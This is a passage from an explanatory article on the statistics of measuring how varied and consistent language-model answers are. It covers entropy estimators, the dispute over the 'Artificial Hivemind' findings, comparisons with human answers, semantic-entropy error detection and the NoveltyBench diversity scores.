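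The reference value is imperfect because even 100 responses can miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that each additional ten responses added little information well before the total reached 100, which makes a large error less likely. If the reference is still somewhat low, even the hybrid's true error is larger than the table shows. The reference also depends on the same automatic grouping as the estimates. If the software wrongly separated two paraphrases, the entropy could be too high, and this test would not detect the mistake.

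Corrections can also make the entropy estimate too high. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 12B very rarely gave a second distinct answer, but that answer happened to appear among the first ten responses. If an answer with a true probability of 1% appears once in ten responses, its observed share is 10%. This already inflates the entropy estimate, and a correction for unseen answers raises it further.

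### Tests with known answers

Simulations need no separate reference value, because the researcher chooses the true probabilities. McCabe and Huang simulated 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 groups, drew ten items from each, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared existing estimators with their own, SENECA. It searches for an unseen share that is about what a sample of ten would be expected to miss if that share and the adjusted shares of the seen groups were correct.

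The table gives the range of average errors (root mean squared error) across eight families of distributions:

| Estimator | At most 10 groups | More than 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

The choice of estimator makes little difference when there are few groups, but plain counts are clearly the worst of the three when there are many. Estimators with less bias, such as the corrected ones, tend to vary more from one sample to the next. McCabe and Huang also note that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, so it is sensible to report the plain entropy, a corrected value and the number of singletons together. If the two entropies are far apart, the sample is probably too small.

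### Comparing models fairly

A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the same number of responses is drawn from each. Suppose one model has 5 possible answers and another has 50, and each model gives all its answers equally often. Ten responses will contain, on average, about 4.5 different answers from the first model and 9.1 from the second. The second model therefore appears to have about twice as many answers as the first, when it actually has ten times as many.

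*What and Whose Knowledge?* deals with this by comparing samples with equal coverage. It estimates the coverage of each model's claims on a topic, then discards claims at random until every model's coverage matches the lowest. In the example, ten responses cover only 18% of the second model's distribution, while a single response covers 20% of the first's. The comparison is then between one distinct answer and 9.1, close to the true ratio of 1 to 10. The drawback is that the method can discard most of the data from the less varied model, as it does here.

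### How uncertain is a figure from ten responses?

Ten responses form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each response belongs to nine of them. If they were treated as independent, the standard error of the pair agreement of 0.40 would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 45), or 0.07, which is much too small.

The *jackknife* gives a more realistic figure. The researcher leaves out each response in turn and recalculates the result. Leaving out a river answer gives a pair agreement of 0.36, leaving out a thief gives 0.44, and leaving out the weaver gives 0.50. The standard error is

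√((N − 1) / N × sum of (each result − their mean)²)

For the ten answers, the standard error of pair agreement is 0.15, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.70. Ten responses are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always repeats itself from one that almost never does, but not to make much finer distinctions. If the true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.13 with ten responses, 0.05 with 50 and 0.04 with 100.

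Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, draws new sets of ten from the original ten with replacement. This is risky for measures of repetition because the same response can be drawn twice and then count as a match. For the ten answers about time, the resampled sets have an average pair agreement of 0.46 instead of 0.40, the same error that squaring the shares gives. They also tend to contain fewer groups than the original. Drawing smaller sets without replacement avoids these false matches, but the researcher has to allow for the smaller size when calculating the standard error.

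### Choosing the number of responses

Ten responses per prompt became common in semantic entropy research mainly because that number works reasonably well for flagging likely errors. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. Flagging errors can work even if every score is too low, as long as the more uncertain questions score higher than the others. But measuring how much a model's answers vary requires accurate scores.

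The number of responses needed depends on the prompt. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that a count-based version of semantic entropy approaches the true value as responses accumulate. The bound on its error is looser when there are more groups or when the rarest group is less common. A question with one obvious answer may need only a few responses, while a request for story ideas may need hundreds.

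In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) therefore let the number of responses vary. They start with a range of plausible group probabilities and update it after each response to estimate the entropy and how uncertain that estimate is. They stop sampling when the uncertainty is small enough. They also use the model's probabilities for individual responses to set a minimum probability for each group. For example, if the response "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, the Paris group must have a probability of at least 0.5, even if it has appeared only once. On average, their method needed 59% as many responses as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect errors equally well.

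### Many prompts

A claim about a model in general needs many prompts, and the prompt should be the unit of analysis. One hundred prompts with ten responses each give 100 values of pair agreement, one per prompt. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √100. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent would ignore that some prompts have one obvious answer and others have many.

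For a fixed total number of responses, using more prompts usually makes the average more precise than collecting more responses per prompt. Suppose true pair agreement varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, and ten responses per prompt estimate each prompt's agreement with a standard error of 0.15. The average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of √((0.25² + 0.15²) / 100), or 0.03. Dividing the same 1,000 responses among 20 prompts, with 50 each, gives about 0.06, because extra responses per prompt don't reduce the differences between prompts.

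Adding prompts reduces random error but not bias. If the entropy estimate is too low on every prompt, the average over 10,000 prompts will also be too low, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. Pair agreement works better here because its errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its 155 topics, not individual claims. Resampling whole prompts or topics with replacement is safe, unlike resampling responses, because the software never compares responses to different prompts. When two models answer the same prompts, calculating the difference on each prompt and averaging those differences is better still, because it removes the variation that both models share.

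### Rare behaviour

Finding no examples of a behaviour does not mean that its rate is zero. If a model does something with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in N independent responses is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For larger samples this is close to 3/N.

| Responses without an example | Highest compatible rate |
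|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The Good–Turing estimate can be falsely reassuring when every sampled answer is the same. It estimates the chance of a new answer from the share of answers that appeared exactly once, so after 100 identical answers the estimate is zero. The true chance could still be 3%, in which case about 30 of every thousand people who asked the same question would get an answer that never appeared in the test.

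## What counts as unusually similar: the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Answers to the same question share a topic, some vocabulary and often a format, so they would be fairly similar whoever wrote them. If fifty responses to one prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, where the maximum is 1, that number by itself doesn't show that they are unusually similar. To show that, a researcher needs a *baseline*, the level of similarity expected from a stated cause other than the one being tested.

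The choice of baseline is central to a dispute between Jiang and colleagues, who reported an "Artificial Hivemind" in October 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-examined the evidence in September 2026. The original paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to the broadcaster KQED. Jiang's team shared responses from 43 of its models with Schaeffer's team, so both could analyse some of the same data.

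### The evidence for a hivemind

Jiang and colleagues wanted prompts that people really use, so they took a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o pick out about 26,000 English requests with more than one good answer, such as "Write a May the 4th joke." They named the resulting dataset Infinity-Chat. To check GPT-4o's selection, they showed 100 of the requests to three people each, and a majority judged 89 of them open-ended.

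They then gave 100 of the prompts to more than 70 models and drew 50 responses per prompt from each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They used an OpenAI model to turn the responses into embeddings. For each model and prompt, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, and this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. In another test, "Artificial Hivemind" pooled 1,250 responses to each prompt from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

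These results held up under several changes, including *min-p* sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one and so allows a higher temperature without producing gibberish. Even at temperature 2, 81% of pairs had a similarity above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8. In a test with 30 prompts, average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to two different wordings of the same request.

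In the paper's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw just two main clusters, river and weaver, in a plot of the responses. They acknowledged that this two-cluster description might be too simple and that embeddings might miss some creative variation. They still concluded that developers need to address the lack of variety in training.

### One river and many small alternatives

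Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They chose 12 topics before collecting any data and drew 50 responses per model for each topic. Two-dimensional plots like the original captured only 25% to 41% of the variance in the embeddings, so they left out most of the variation.

They therefore looked for clusters in embeddings with many more dimensions, using a mixture model, HDBSCAN and spectral clustering. They also applied the three methods to 2,150 of the original time metaphors, from the 43 models whose responses they had:

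| Method | Clusters per topic, newer models | Clusters in the original time metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral clustering | 4–23 | 4 |

None of these analyses found two clusters, but a method that can find from 4 to 44 clusters in the same responses is not a useful way to count ideas. The count also depends on the settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 15 to 50, it found exactly two clusters in the original responses. The clustering results are therefore weak evidence for either side.

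The text itself is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the responses, record everything that each response compared time to. Some responses offered several metaphors and count once for each, so the rows overlap in the two columns that cover all responses:

| Time is compared to | Newer models, all 750 responses | Newer models, 617 responses with one metaphor | Original models, all 2,150 responses |
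|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

Rivers dominate every column, followed by a long list of rare alternatives, and the weaver is never a second main cluster. The newer models made 37 different comparisons in all. About 90% of the original responses mention a river, so most of the 42 clusters the mixture model found in them are probably different ways of writing about rivers.

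The effective number depends heavily on how the lists are counted. Only 132 of the 750 newer responses were lists, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in them. The lists came from five of the 15 models. Three Gemini models answered with a list more than 80% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. Similarly, in the original data, removing one Qwen model that wrote out its brainstorming lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

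Both ways of counting are reasonable. Someone who receives a list of five metaphors gets five ideas, and 6.23 reflects that. The lower figure, 1.86, is closer to the variety people would see if the model always chose one metaphor for them. It is also below 2, the value for two equally common metaphors. So, if anything, the correction to the original description makes the responses look more concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the responses are concentrated.

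They argue that the correction still affects how developers should fix the problem. Developers might have to retrain models that produced only two metaphors to get a third, but a better prompt might be enough if the models already produce others occasionally. This is plausible, but the rare metaphors came largely from the few models that wrote lists, and the researchers did not test whether every model produces them.

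The labels seem reliable enough for these conclusions. Another instance of Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 responses from each collection without seeing the first set of labels. The main comparison it identified was already in the first set for all 100 newer responses and 96 of the original ones. Two copies of one model could make the same mistakes, but it is easy to check whether a metaphor mentions a river. The exact effective number is less certain because it depends on choices such as whether to count "ocean" and "tide" separately from "river".

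### Whether time is a typical topic

Time turned out to be an unusually repetitive subject. Two responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.854 for time, the highest of the 12 topics, and 0.741 for food, the lowest. In a separate exercise, Claude Fable 5 assigned one main idea to each of 100 responses per topic. The table compares those labels with the average similarity of all 750 responses, which follows from the spread that Schaeffer and colleagues report:

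| Topic | Average similarity | Share of the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.70 | 68% | 1.6 |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24% | 4.4 |
| Travel | 0.65 | 42% | 3.0 |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23% | 4.9 |
| Food | 0.57 | 24% | 4.3 |

Metaphors about time score as repetitive on every measure here, but the results for other topics depend on the measure. Metaphors about hope have more similar embeddings than metaphors about travel, yet they contain a wider range of ideas. Across all 12 topics, the rankings by spread and by the share of the most common idea had a correlation of 0.68.

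Even two measures based on the same embeddings can disagree. *Effective rank* measures roughly how many directions the embeddings vary in. It is calculated from each direction's share of the variance, so responses that vary equally in 20 unrelated directions have an effective rank of 20, however small the variation is. Within each model, time had the second-highest effective rank of the 12 topics, although it had the least spread. The responses stayed close to the river metaphor but differed in many small ways. Anyone who calls one topic "less diverse" than another therefore needs to specify whether they mean the amount of variation or the number of directions.

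### A more demanding baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of responses to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8. But two responses to different prompts might be a description of an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that, even if they came from two people who disagreed completely.

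They proposed a more demanding baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These responses still share a topic and a task. They took responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared and separated them by idea in two ways. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in each of 100 responses per prompt. For 50 prompts, they grouped the responses' embeddings with a clustering algorithm and compared responses from different clusters.

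| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Very few | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt and model, original study with min-p | Not given | 81% | 61% |

The clusters are the weaker of the two methods because they come from the same embeddings that determine the similarity scores. The labels come from the text alone and give a similar median, which is reassuring.

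A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal for two different ideas. Even 0.8 does not reliably indicate repetition, since between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas exceed it. But 61% of the original pairs exceeded 0.8, 1.9 times the rate for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different labels. Answering the same prompt accounts for much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured, but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

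A rough calculation gives an idea of what remains. Suppose a share s of the original pairs express the same idea, and all of those score above 0.8. If the rest exceed 0.8 at the rate for different labels, then

0.61 = s + (1 − s) × 0.20

which makes s about 0.51. With the rate for different clusters, it is about 0.43. Some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, so the true share would have to be higher. On this reasoning, at least two in five pairs from the original study repeated an idea.

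That figure depends on the two sets of pairs being otherwise comparable, which is doubtful. The 61% is for two responses from the same model, while the different-idea pairs seem to come from a pool of 43 models. Two responses from one model may share style as well as ideas, so a baseline limited to same-model pairs could be higher, and the remaining gap smaller.

The baseline also varies between prompts. For the 15 labelled prompts, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. With a threshold of 0.8, a researcher would miss a lot of repetition on prompts with a low baseline and count different ideas as repeats on prompts with a high one. Across these prompts, a randomly chosen pair with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers who use a threshold should therefore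 set it separately for each prompt, using labelled pairs.

The test of the 50 most similar responses needs a baseline too. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many models would appear if the 50 were a random draw from all 1,250. Each model contributes 50 responses, and the chance that a random draw contains none of them is about 0.125. The expected number of models is then

25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 21.9

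The observed figure of eight is closer to one, the result for completely distinct models, than to 22, the result expected from a random draw. But the 50 most similar responses are not a random draw, so 22 is only a rough guide. Nobody in this dispute has measured the proper baseline, which is how many of 25 varied writers appear among the 50 most similar answers.

The central measurement does hold up with the newer models. On the metaphor prompts, two responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, and the newer models showed no sign of being more varied by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published evidence does not establish that the hivemind is real, but that they have not settled whether it is.

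Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026. Its abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect" and does not mention the re-analysis.

### Rewording the prompt

The two teams also disagree about whether the remedy has to come from training. Jiang and colleagues think it does, partly because min-p sampling did not make responses much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out others. They also point to human ratings collected by the developers of min-p, which on re-analysis showed that min-p had no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. The original paper did not show that any change to training would help.

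To test a cheaper remedy, they tried five other wordings of the metaphor prompt on all 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model to work out what most models would write and do something else. The wording with the largest overall effect began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." It had these effects, averaged over the topics:

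| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of all responses | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Effective rank of all responses | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the commonest idea, among classified responses | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Effective rank almost tripled, while the number of ideas rose by about a fifth, which could easily be chance (the smallest p-value in the tests of idea counts was 0.39). Someone evaluating these responses would therefore report a large gain in diversity if they looked only at the embeddings, but no clear change if they only counted ideas.

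The poet prompt may have mostly produced new imagery and phrasing for old ideas. Embeddings reflect both wording and content, so measured variation would increase even then. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the poet prompt made responses about 26% shorter.

Another possibility is that the idea count missed many new ideas. It included an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 labelled responses expressed it, and left responses with other ideas unclassified. If a prompt led to forty new metaphors that each appeared once, none of them would count. The share of unclassified responses rose from 20% with the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% with the two rewordings that the researchers labelled. Reading those responses would help determine which explanation is right.

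The most common idea's share fell, which suggests that the rewording had some effect on content. However, the researchers did not measure quality, so the new metaphors could be fresher or just stranger. The experiment shows that prompting can change the similarity scores considerably, which contradicts any claim that only training can.

### Comparing models with people

Neither team had a usable human baseline. One is needed because the concern is that models will narrow human expression, which they can do only if their answers vary less than what people would otherwise write. People have long compared time to a river, a habit Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80% of people also chose a river, the models would be reproducing human taste accurately.

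The same problem affects exact duplicates. How often they should occur depends on how many good answers people normally give to the prompt. Two models that return an identical motto look suspicious, but even two people will often complete "as busy as a" the same way.

Collecting human answers has become difficult because people can paste in answers from a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with crowdworkers on three prompts, but suspected that models had written most of the submissions and so did not use them as a baseline. A credible dataset of human answers would need a way to verify who wrote each one. *NoveltyBench* includes human answers, but to different prompts.

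To avoid collecting new answers, Davey and colleagues used OpenAssistant, an existing set of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt, and drew 50 responses to each prompt from 23 open models. They used the same embedding model and sampling settings as the original study.

| Two answers to the same prompt, from | Cosine similarity | Overlap in four-character sequences |
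|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| Different models | 0.750 | Not reported |
| Different people | 0.657 | 0.133 |

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity of the answers' four-character sequences, which is computed without embeddings. Two answers from one model overlapped about twice as much as two people's answers did, so the result does not depend on the choice of embedding model. With two other embedding models, the language models' answers were also more similar than people's in all 13 languages.

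The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have affected the comparison. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the overlap hardly changed, at 0.268 for the models and 0.130 for people. But this often compares the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one, and openings may be the most formulaic part. For 63% of model-prompt combinations, none of the 50 responses was as short as the human answers, so a better test would have to ask the models for shorter ones.

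Five of the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers included that text when they measured similarity. Stock phrases in the reasoning could make those models look more repetitive than their answers were. But this cannot explain the overall result, because all 23 models were more repetitive than the human baseline on both measures in the table.

A low similarity score can also mean that a model writes badly. The smallest models often produced incoherent text in languages other than English, which lowered their scores. Of the 253 pairs of different models, 245 were more alike than people were, and each of the eight exceptions included one of two very small models. In Basque, different models were less alike than different people, and character overlap within a model was almost the same as between people. In the other languages too, models tended to show a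 larger gap from people when they translated better into the language.

Comparing one model with several people is fair for studying what happens when many people consult the same chatbot. It is less useful for judging whether a model is more repetitive than a person, because nobody can ask a person the same question fifty times and get independent answers. The closest match is between different models and different people, where the gap is smaller (0.750 against 0.657), but Davey and colleagues made this comparison with only one embedding model and without cutting the answers to the same length.

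They reported an average similarity of 0.657 between different people's answers, which is lower than the baseline in the earlier dispute, a median of 0.70 to 0.72 between models' answers with different ideas. Some of the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to answering the same prompt may come from a style that models share. The prompts, languages and lengths differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would have people and models answer the same prompts at similar lengths, with the ideas labelled in both sets of answers.

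## What agreement and variation say about a model

Even when a model's responses are more alike than a suitable baseline, the number alone doesn't explain why. Ten matching answers can have several causes:

| Possible cause | Example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | "Paris" for the capital of France | Check the answer against a reliable source |
| The model is reliably wrong | A popular misconception, repeated every time | The same check |
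| Training has narrowed its choices | "Marcus" for a random male name | Sample from an earlier stage of the model's training |
| The prompt permits little else | A question with only two allowed labels | Ask again without the restriction |

High variation is just as ambiguous. A model that gives a different year for the same battle each time is probably guessing, but one that gives different numbers when asked to roll a die is doing what the user wanted. The responses may also differ only in wording, or differ because some are gibberish.

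Variation is easiest to interpret when a question has a single right answer, because at most one of the conflicting answers can be correct. If a model's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, at least 40% of them are wrong. Accuracy on that question therefore can't exceed the share of the most common answer. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, because the most common answer may be wrong.

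### Using disagreement to flag errors

Farquhar and colleagues use the word *confabulation* for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. They used semantic entropy to detect such errors without knowing the right answer.

They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five collections. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics problems. They left out any background passages that came with the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

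For each question, they took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt and marked it right or wrong. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy. AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a right one, averaged 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Three alternatives did worse:

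- Ordinary entropy, which treats every rewording as a different answer, reached 0.69.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal state also reached 0.69.
- Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70.

An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but far from decisive. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the uncertainty scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the correct answers, or 90 of them, would also flag about 44 of the wrong ones. Withholding all the flagged answers would raise accuracy from 90% to about 93.5% on the answers that remain.

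Long responses need an extra step because a regenerated sentence can differ in topic without differing on the facts. In a biography, for example, the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

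Later results vary a lot. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, against 0.82 for the best run of the rival detector it proposes, which combines 31 signals. Researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own, so 0.60 may be unfairly low. Hoche and colleagues got better results by replacing the comparison rule.

### Errors that every sample repeats

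A better comparison rule can't help when there is no disagreement to find. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this problem directly. They drew 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. They then tested several detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions:

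| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from its definition. If all the samples fall into one group, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. A correct answer can only tie with that score or exceed it, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight individual results were slightly above 0.5, presumably because the detector used different samples or a different formula from those used to sort the errors.

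The classifiers did much better, so a model's internal state must contain some information about errors that its answers don't. Liang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a very small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question were all the same wrong result, while its internal state resembled that of an uncertain model. But the classifiers need training on answers already marked right or wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the average for self-consistent errors, without the second model, fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

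A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among the same number of repeats from one model, but it is not proof.

Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones per hundred questions, and a larger model makes 10 of each, the share of errors that semantic entropy will miss rises from a quarter to a half.

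Two details of the method probably make self-consistent errors look more common than they are. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives its most likely answer more often than at temperature 1, where some of these errors might vary. Even when all 15 samples match, the chance of a different answer on the next draw could be 18%.

Measuring variation can also miss errors in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later claims were also almost four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858).

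One likely reason is that the first false claim becomes part of the text the model is continuing. If a biography wrongly says that someone trained as a doctor, the model may then be quite consistent about which hospital employed them. The drop in entropy alone doesn't determine the detection rate, because that also depends on how true claims score. But it is a reason not to treat the low-entropy parts of a long answer as verified.

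Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, not systematic ones. Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Variety and usefulness in NoveltyBench

Users often want varied answers to open-ended requests. *NoveltyBench*, whose classifier counts two responses as different if a user would benefit from seeing both, measures how much useful variety models provide. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing or opinions, and took 1,000 more from real ChatGPT conversations. They drew ten responses per prompt from each of 20 models, at temperature 1.

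Their first score, *distinct*, is the number of different answers among the ten. The second, *utility*, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads the responses in order and has an 80% chance of asking for another after each one. If response i has quality uᵢ, on a scale from 1 to 10, then

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × sum of 0.8^(i − 1) × uᵢ over the responses that differ from all earlier ones

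A separate model rates the quality. Repeated answers add nothing, so a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, and one that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10. These are some of the results:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
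| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Ranking models only by how many different answers they give would put the wrong model first. Llama 3.2 1B has the most varied answers of all 20 models, but its utility is barely higher than that of a model endlessly repeating one perfect answer. Together, these two scores imply that its new answers typically have a quality of only about 3 or 4 out of 10. The same estimate for Gemma 2 2B is about 6 or 7.

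Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers, most clearly in Gemma 2, where the number of distinct answers fell from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03 as size increased. There were several exceptions, including Llama 3.1 405B, which gave more distinct answers than Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o, which gave more than GPT-4o mini. Even where the pattern holds, size may not be the cause, because developers can train models of different sizes differently.

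To compare people with models, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five of GPT-4o's published answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they named seven different people, while four of GPT-4o's five answers were Maryam Mirzakhani.

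Zhang and colleagues consider their own answers a rough minimum for human diversity because the eight people who answered all work or study at the same institution. That is plausible for opinions about cars, but they knew what the benchmark was for, which could have led them to avoid obvious answers.

The comparison is also between one model and eight people. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any one person would probably recommend the same car each time. It is not obvious whether a model should behave like one adviser with a settled view or like a crowd, and the benchmark doesn't test which one users prefer.

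The models could give more varied answers than they usually did. When Zhang and colleagues left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models of the time roughly matched the human level. Those answers were not independent, but they show that a low *distinct* score measures which answers a model tends to give, and that the model may be able to give a much wider range.

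All 20 models are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) re-examined the relation between variety and ability in a broader set of models. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test correlated at −0.59 with the variety of responses to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, measured by embeddings, but at only −0.32 with *NoveltyBench* utility. With about two dozen models, −0.32 is compatible with no relation. The second correlation may be weaker because utility also depends on quality, which raises the scores of more capable models.

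They also found that variety within a response barely predicts variety between responses. In one creativity test, models list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the models tested, yet 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar". Across 27 models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.06 with *NoveltyBench* utility.

### Counting only the responses that work

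*Preference tuning* trains a model towards responses that people or a scoring model prefer. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, show that whether it makes a model's output less varied, as many researchers believe, can depend on whether bad responses count. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 that were trained in different ways, including base models, models trained on example answers and preference-tuned models.

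Most of their evidence comes from 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes the input a program will receive and lets the model decide what the program does with it. A program passes the quality test if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return identical outputs for all the inputs, even if their code differs, so no model is needed to judge meaning.

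Ignoring quality, preference-tuned models often looked less diverse. Counting only valid programs reversed the result, because preference tuning greatly increased the number that ran. An invented example shows how both findings can be true:

| | Base model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 100 | 100 |
| Programs that run | 10 | 60 |
| Different programs among those that run | 9 | 30 |
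| Share of working programs that are different | 90% | 50% |

The tuned model repeats itself more but still produces over three times as many different working programs. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where preference-tuned models produced less diverse valid programs but more than made up for it by producing more of them.

The quality test is lenient, since a program that always returns zero would pass. The paper's formula for comparing pairs of programs is also flawed, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. Five identical working programs and five that crash would score 25/45, or 0.56, while ten identical working programs would score 0. If the paper's software follows this formula, it inflates the scores of models that fail about half the time.

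Their second experiment, on 100 creative writing prompts, does not have this problem. There, GPT-4.1 mini rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity, and the diversity of a pair was

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

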